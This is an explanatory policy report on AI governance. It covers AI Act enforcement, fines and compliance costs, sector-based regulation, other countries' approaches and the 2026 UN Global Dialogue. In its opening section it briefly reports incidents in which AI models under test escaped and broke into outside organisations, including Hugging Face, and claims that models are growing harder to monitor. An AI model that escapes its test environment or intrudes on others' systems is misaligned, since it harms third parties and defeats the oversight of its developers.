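The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission has since added an enforcement team of 38, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

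#### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

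OpenAI and Anthropic have received closer attention, OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic after it disclosed on 31 July that a model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. A second set of questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, but the Commission has refused to publish the number of incidents.

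The European Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Officially, it has only requested information and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found a breach or imposed a fine.

A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not apply to them. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission could also argue that the incidents show a failure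 to assess risks properly.

Scannell has the stronger argument on the Act's wording, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that escaped, but the official has the stronger one on its purpose. If the exemption covers escapes, a provider must report a dangerous fault in a product but might have no obligation to the AI Office under the Act when an unreleased and possibly more capable model attacks another company. Lawmakers could settle this more reliably than a court by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects outsiders.

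In an open letter in November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about training compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

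### How do the fines compare with the cost of compliance?

The Act sets three main levels of maximum fine. For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |
| Misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

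Under the rules that national authorities enforce, the *lower* amount applies to small and medium-sized companies. If the loan program's provider has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for poor oversight design is €120,000. If an authority detects one breach in 20 and always imposes the maximum, the average fine per breach is €6,000. With a fine of €15 million and the same detection rate, the average would be €750,000. Better inspections therefore matter most for small providers, which higher fines could bankrupt. An authority can also take a system off the market, which may worry a company with only one product more than a fine.

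The most detailed cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. A study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, assumed an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop:

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
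| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, but it applies to a company that had done none of this work before. The Commission expected much lower costs for providers, about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. It estimated the cost of the deployer's oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

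The largest potential expense is the quality management system. The study estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, warned in 2021 that a small company with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, roughly the highest set-up estimate plus a year's maintenance. The CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have such a system, and that one system can cover several products. Both points are fair, but neither does much to reduce the cost for a young company with a single product.

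None of these figures is a reliable guide to costs in 2027. They predate the final Act, the 2026 amendment and the technical standards, and they are gross costs, with nothing subtracted for the value of the harm that compliance prevents.

The estimate of €8,000 a year for human oversight looks especially low. At €40 an hour, it pays for 200 hours, enough to review 1,200 files for ten minutes each. The loan agent described earlier proposes 50 refusals a day, so the bank would use up the year's budget in 24 working days. The bank would then have to spend far more than the Commission expected or have its officers review files much faster. A deployer that budgets by the official estimate may end up with nominal oversight, which inspectors find hardest to detect.

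### Can general consumer law fill the gap?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

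General law has the advantage of already being in force. The FTC can apply it without deciding whether a system is high-risk or whether a model has passed a computing threshold. If a company falsely says that people monitor its AI agents, that statement may be deceptive under rules that long predate AI. The FTC can therefore compare a company's published safety framework with its internal records.

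But a deception case depends on what the company promised, so a company that promised little is harder to accuse. The FTC can also call a practice unfair without any promise, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. That is difficult to prove when a laboratory accident harms another company. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of these broad rules. It usually seeks an order to make the company change its conduct, and can demand penalties if the company breaks that order.

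## One law, sector rules or shared principles?

A government that wants AI to be safe, transparent and under human oversight can pass one law for all sectors, add AI requirements to the separate laws on machines, aircraft or medical devices, or give its existing regulators a common set of principles to apply. These are the three main designs. The EU started mainly with a single new law. It then postponed much of that law, and its 2026 amendment moved part of it towards the sector design. In the US, the FTC can investigate OpenAI under a consumer law that long predates AI.

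### One law for every sector

The best argument for a single law is that it covers people whom no sector law protects. The maker of a packaging robot already had to show that it was safe before selling it, but nobody had to show anything similar for a program that ranks job applicants or estimates whether a borrower will repay. The AI Act gives people the same basic protections against both kinds of program, and a provider that sells to banks and employers can work from one set of definitions.

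The best objection to a general law is that it sorts systems too crudely. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act do not follow the risk-based approach it claims to take. The Act relies on categories lawmakers fixed in advance and does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. A program that decides on €200 overdrafts is therefore in the same high-risk class as one that decides on mortgages. Ebers supports risk-based rules and thinks the Act contains the tools to correct the problem. With a fixed list, though, a company can usually tell whether its system is covered without first estimating how much harm the system might do.

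The amendment narrowed one of these categories, AI that is high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Union concedes in the recitals that the old definition risked classing more AI as high-risk than the risks justified. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

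Software that stops a packaging robot's arm when a worker reaches in is clearly a safety component, unlike software that orders spare parts. Software that plans the fastest path for the arm is harder to classify, because it counts as a safety component if an error could swing the arm into someone. The maker therefore has to analyse what happens when the software fails before it can know whether the law requires a full risk analysis.

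### What changes for a maker of AI-controlled machinery?

The amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, which already included cars and aircraft.

The requirements should reappear in machinery law, because the Commission has to add them through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new rules must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. They must also give a level of protection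 consistent with the Act.

For the company that makes the packaging robot, the change looks like this:

| | Original AI Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act, alongside the Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
| Start of the AI requirements | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Conformity assessment | Machinery procedure, with the AI Act's requirements included | Machinery procedure |
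| Standards that give a presumption of conformity | AI Act standards | AI Act standards until machinery law has its own |
| Oversight duties of the factory that uses the robot | Article 26 of the AI Act | Workplace safety law |
| Penalties | AI Act fines | National penalties under machinery law |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Act already made its requirements part of the product's ordinary assessment and let companies add AI risks to their existing quality systems, so the main saving is that manufacturers avoid having to reconcile two laws. According to a note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, industry has received the change well.

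The timetable is awkward, though. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the product-testing company Intertek, stresses that the Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. The AI requirements may follow more than 18 months later. A company designing a robot in 2027 has to comply with the new machinery law while the Commission is still writing the part on AI.

The company can make a reasonable guess by following the AI Act's standards, which will also count under machinery law until machinery law has its own standards. But only the standard on quality management is official so far. The AI Act's exception for systems already on the market doesn't settle what happens to older robots. The delegated acts will determine whether the company can keep selling an unchanged model after August 2028.

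The move also separates the provider's duties from the deployer's. Suppose the company's tests show that the camera often misses dark gloves in poor light. Under the new rules, the company should still have to warn the factory. Article 26 would have required the factory to assign competent overseers, monitor the robot and report risks to the company. Read literally, Article 26 no longer applies to this robot, and the Commission does not have to copy it into machinery law.

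Workplace safety law fills much of this gap, since employers must already train people to use dangerous equipment. It works well for injuries such as a crushed hand, but less well for the harms that modern machines can cause without injuring anyone.

For example, the robot's camera might also measure how fast each worker packs, so that managers can rank the workers. AI that evaluates workers' performance is on the AI Act's own high-risk list, whatever machine it runs on. The ranking feature would therefore come under the AI Act from 2 December 2027 and the safety stop under machinery law by August 2028, so the company would need a separate set of documents for each.

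#### The case for and against sector laws

The main strength of sector laws is that the people who apply them know the hazard. A machinery inspector who has examined hundreds of robot arms knows how long one takes to stop, and can judge whether a worker has time to press the stop button. A general AI authority would have to learn such details for every kind of product.

The main objection is that requirements can diverge when each sector has its own version. The amendment already treats aviation and machinery differently. When the Commission writes rules under seven articles of EU aviation law, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", whereas for machinery it must ensure that the new rules reflect them. In aviation, the Commission could presumably consider human oversight and then leave it out for a good technical reason. That may be sensible for a system that must react faster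 than a pilot can, but a company that supplies both industries can no longer assume that "oversight" means the same in each.

### When can product law replace the AI Act's requirements?

Eleven groups of products remain in Section A, including lifts, toys and medical devices. For these, lawmakers added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act when two conditions are met:

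- The product's own law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement it replaces.
- The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

The maker of the skin cancer app already has to manage risks under medical device law, so the Commission might decide that a second risk management process adds nothing. To meet the conditions, it would have to compare the detailed requirements of that law with those of the AI Act, not just state that medical devices are well regulated. If medical device law does not require the maker to check whether the training data represents patients with dark skin, the Commission should leave that requirement of the AI Act in place.

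The word "or" in the first condition could create a loophole. A product law may protect health very well but barely address discrimination. A company could then argue that equal protection of health is enough to remove a requirement that also protects people from discrimination. The second condition should block this argument, because overall protection would fall, but the Commission has to apply it carefully.

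Schnitzer and colleagues counted 87 separate requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Comparing each with 11 groups of product law would be a lot of work, with 957 comparisons, and Article 2(13) also covers the duties in Articles 17 to 25. Many comparisons will be easy, but the Commission must finish by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If the Commission acts on the last day and Parliament and the Council take all six months, makers will learn the final rules six months before the duties start.

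Article 2(13) does not allow the Commission to limit Article 26. A hospital that uses an AI scanner will still have to assign competent overseers under the AI Act, while a factory that uses an AI robot will not. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the separate approach to machinery by the sector's specific nature and the need to simplify its rules, without mentioning the duties of deployers such as the factory. Article 2(13) also applies only to AI in regulated products, so the provider of a loan program cannot use it, however strict banking law becomes.

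The selective method seems better than moving a whole sector out, because it requires someone to show that the protection is equal before a requirement is dropped. With machinery, lawmakers moved the sector out first and told the Commission to restore the protection later.

### Overlap with data protection and other digital laws

The problem for the loan program is overlap with other general laws. A single refusal can fall under the AI Act, the GDPR, discrimination law and the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which lets applicants ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

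Graux, Garstka and colleagues studied this overlap for the European Parliament in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025). They found that each law was justified on its own, but that together the laws created overlapping duties and considerable complexity. For example, a bank has to describe the same program and many of the same risks twice, once in the fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act and again in the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

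The 2026 amendment tackles such overlaps in several ways besides letting the bank reuse parts of its data protection assessment. The text from the Future of Life Institute contains these:

- **Cybersecurity:** a system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.
- **Standards:** the Commission must ask for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.
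- **Assessment bodies:** an outside body that checks products can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and product law, where the product law allows it.
- **Authorities:** equality bodies and similar authorities can get a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority.

The rule on cybersecurity goes furthest, because complying with one law counts as meeting the other's cybersecurity requirements. This works because both laws are meant to prevent much the same attacks. The two impact assessments are harder to merge. One mainly covers whether the bank handles personal data lawfully and safely, and the other covers who could be harmed by the bank's decisions. A bank might protect every customer's data perfectly and still refuse too many self-employed applicants. The bank can save time by copying a description from one document to the other, but it still has to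 assess both issues.

The rule on authorities also involves a trade-off. A company can send its files to one authority instead of four. But an equality body that suspects discrimination depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority passes on the files, although it keeps any existing powers to ask the company directly.

### Common principles for existing regulators

The United Kingdom chose shared principles in a March 2023 white paper. The paper set out five: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields and did not propose a new law at that point. Human oversight is not one of the five, so a regulator that wants to require it has to derive it from the principles on accountability or redress.

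The advantage of this design is speed. A financial regulator already knows how lenders behave and has powers over them, and it can issue guidance on loan programs without waiting for parliament to define AI. If a new kind of system appears, the regulator can revise the guidance within months. By contrast, the EU took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into law, and then had to amend it before most of its duties had started.

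The objection to shared principles is that they give regulators no new powers and individuals no new rights. A regulator inspects lenders and can fine them if their software treats borrowers unfairly. No comparable regulator supervises employers that use similar software to reject job applicants, so those applicants must rely on discrimination or data protection law. Shared principles work best in fields that were already well regulated, which are not necessarily the fields where AI does the most harm.

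Two regulators can also interpret "appropriate transparency" differently, so someone refused a mortgage might get a detailed explanation while someone refused a flat by a letting agent's program gets a single sentence.

### How South Korea, Colorado and China combined the requirements

Other governments have combined these approaches in different ways. Several of their rules have since changed, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

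| | Safety | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act as passed in December 2024 | Risk management for "high-impact" AI and the largest models | Notice that a product uses such AI, labels on generated content, explanations where technically possible | Operators of high-impact AI arrange human supervision |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 as passed in May 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments | Developers inform deployers; deployers inform consumers and give reasons for adverse decisions | Appeal to a person, where technically feasible |
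| United Kingdom, white paper of March 2023 | A principle that regulators apply | A principle that regulators apply | No separate principle |
| China, rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI issued from 2021 to 2023 | Security assessments for services that can influence public opinion | Registration of algorithms, labels, notice to users | Providers screen content, officials supervise providers |

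South Korea's act most resembles the EU's. It is a single law that covers uses such as hiring and loan decisions, and it combines requirements for operators on risk management, explanations, supervision and records. Its penalties are much lower than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €20,000), which is less than a large bank would spend to employ one more loan officer for a year.

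Colorado also wrote a single law for many sectors, including lending, housing, employment and health care, but aimed it at discrimination. It mostly would not have covered a program that was equally unreliable for everyone. The law provided for human review after a decision, as part of an appeal.

This form of oversight avoids some of the problems of having an officer check every file. The reviewer sees only people who think the program was wrong, and they may bring new evidence. The reviewer also cannot wrongly overturn an approval. But this oversight helps only those who appeal. If a program wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten appeals, even a perfect reviewer corrects only 30 cases. The other 270 people depend on the developer's testing and the deployer's impact assessment.

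China regulated particular technologies one after another, which let officials act quickly when a new one spread. Its rules on generative AI came out less than a year after ChatGPT. They treat control of political content as part of safety, so providers must keep generated text in line with "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and protect personal data. Human oversight largely means that providers and officials watch what the system produces. The rules also give affected people some protection, such as a way to complain, but their main purpose is to protect public order as the state defines it.

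### The Council of Europe's convention

The same words can therefore stand for quite different aims, which makes international agreement difficult. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, tried to settle the aims first. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join.

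Countries that join must take measures to ensure transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to seek a remedy. The convention lets each country choose how to meet these duties, for example through a single law like the EU's, sector laws or existing regulators.

This freedom makes it easier for countries with different legal systems to join, but it also weakens the convention. Each country must cover public bodies and companies acting for them. For other private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks another way, so two members could treat the same private loan program very differently. The convention also lets countries leave out activities that protect national security, where an error can deprive someone of their freedom.

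### The UN Dialogue of July 2026

A much larger group of countries, 163 in all, sent delegations to the United Nations' first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200.

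The organisers split the requirements between two discussions. One covered safe AI and how well different countries' rules work together. The other covered transparency, accountability and human oversight as part of human rights. Both were held on the second morning, and the format allowed simultaneous discussions, so a delegation with only one AI expert may have had to choose between them.

#### What the two discussions covered

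The safety discussion was mostly about evidence. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* (an automatic transcript), Costa Rica's co-chair argued that the world needs a common way to prove that countries and companies follow their AI principles more than it needs new principles. Costa Rica proposed a "minimal viable interoperability" before the next Dialogue, with shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents, common incident reports and tests in many languages. Countries would later work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates.

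The co-chair also warned about who would design those tests. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Countries with that much capacity have more influence over which risks and languages the tests cover.

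Japan's representative said officials had compared the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process with a framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They found far more similarities than gaps, and could explain many of the gaps by social or cultural differences. But both texts are voluntary, and good practices are easier to align than enforceable duties.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said the company built an AI model to match binding rules with standards, but the results were too general. "Transparency", for instance, has broadly the same purpose in an ISO standard and in the EU AI Act. But Ahmed said that the ISO standard requires an explainable model, while the Act requires evidence such as logs. A company could have one without the other. Ahmed concluded that someone has to compare the rules two or three levels further down, one control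 at a time.

In the other discussion, which dealt more with power, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk said that human oversight "cannot be just a rubber stamp", according to the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, also an automatic transcript. Türk wanted an identified person to have the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change or stop a system. A loan officer with ninety seconds per file would not meet that standard. It is stricter than Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not mention time or independence.

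Morocco's minister asked how anyone could "audit our neurons", a problem that testing may not solve. If an algorithm manipulates a child's mind, the child may not notice and an inspector may have nothing to measure.

The officer needs both the safety group's test results and the time to act on them, so neither discussion could have dealt with the loan program by itself.

#### Different priorities

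More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that most groups put safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power and institutions they need. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. The respondents chose to take part, so the submissions do not show what the public wants.

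Business groups emphasized other goals. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for wider adoption of AI, better skills, more access to computing power and data, and interoperable rules.

Governments also differed over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The statements of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! concludes that countries disagree about the need for a human rights approach, and that access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

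A short statement suggests what a government would prioritize in negotiations. Leaving out human rights is weak evidence that the government opposes them, particularly for Japan, which has signed many agreements that mention them. A country without reliable electricity or trained regulators may reasonably see little use in an oversight duty it cannot enforce.

#### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw countries moving closer together:

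1. AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to make national approaches more compatible.

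None of the four mentions transparency or human oversight, even though those subjects made up half of one discussion's title and ranked high in the submissions. Countries could more easily agree that rights matter than agree on who should have the power to stop a system.

The summary also has limited force. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces nothing binding and that governments do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight. The Co-Chairs could describe agreement without committing any country to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. The next Co-Chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will have to work towards common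 understandings at the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

#### Civil society's objections

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but objected that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in it, that some discussions neglected human rights, and that other participants had few chances to speak with governments directly. They also asked the UN to help people from developing countries get visas.

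The coalitions' demands go well beyond the Co-Chairs' Summary. They want governments to ban or suspend some uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. They also want companies to show, before deploying AI in a hospital, court or welfare office, that the system reaches a minimum level of performance for different groups of people. They want benchmarks based on human rights law rather than on measures that vendors choose, an accountable person involved in decisions, and clear deadlines for remedies.

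The minimum performance thresholds that the coalitions call for would fill a gap that European standards seem likely to leave open, since those standards let each provider set its own limits. Governments would also have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, a question they have avoided. The coalitions do not propose figures, and 163 countries would find it very hard to agree on them.

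One of the five, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), had also asked the Dialogue to align existing initiatives so that they do not duplicate each other. Governments that reject a ban on biometric surveillance might still accept that request.

### Why is mutual recognition easier for tests than for rights?

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another country's check, so a company does not have to repeat it. Suppose a laboratory in Japan runs a face-matching system on 100,000 photographs and counts the false matches. A laboratory in Brazil that uses the same photographs and settings should get the same number. Brazil can therefore accept the result if it trusts the Japanese laboratory.

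Suppose the laboratory tests the loan program and finds the 11-point gap in wrongful refusals between salaried and self-employed borrowers. Country A allows a gap of 5 percentage points and country B allows 12. Both countries can accept the test report, but A will reject the program and B will approve it. If A had to recognise B's approval, B's limit would apply to A's citizens, although nobody in A had voted for it.

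| Item | What another country can reuse | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The description of the system and its tests | Whether it covers everything local law requires |
| Face-matching test | The error rate | Whether the photographs resemble its own population |
| Incident report | The facts of what went wrong | Whether to restrict the system |
| Test of human oversight | The method | How well its own officers perform |
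| Gap in loan refusals | The way of measuring it | The size of the gap among its own borrowers, and how large a gap is lawful |

Even test results do not always apply in other countries. A loan program that works for salaried workers in Germany may fail in a country where most people are self-employed, and a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in a language that was less common in its training data. The result of an oversight test applies only to the staff who took it. A country can borrow the method of planting errors among the files, but it has to run the test again in its own banks.

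Traditional trade agreements on product testing offer a partial solution. Under many of them, a laboratory in the exporting country checks a product against the *importing* country's rules. Country B's laboratory could apply A's limit of 5 points and tell the company that the program fails in A. Each country would keep its own law, and the company would deal with one laboratory. This works only if A has written its limit down. If A's law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, B's laboratory would have to guess what A's authorities and courts would accept.

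Judgements about rights are also harder to write down in advance. Whether the police may search for a face in a crowd depends on the crime, the people watched, the available alternatives and the safeguards. The European Court of Human Rights lets countries that have signed the same convention answer such questions somewhat differently. An assessor who certifies a facial recognition system in another country, before it is used, cannot take account of the circumstances of each search.

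Countries can get further on issues where they already make the same judgement. The Co-Chairs singled out the protection of children, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that advanced economies committed at another summit to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Other countries could adopt the same ban without settling their wider disagreements about rights. They would still need a common test of adequate safeguards before one country could rely on another's approval.
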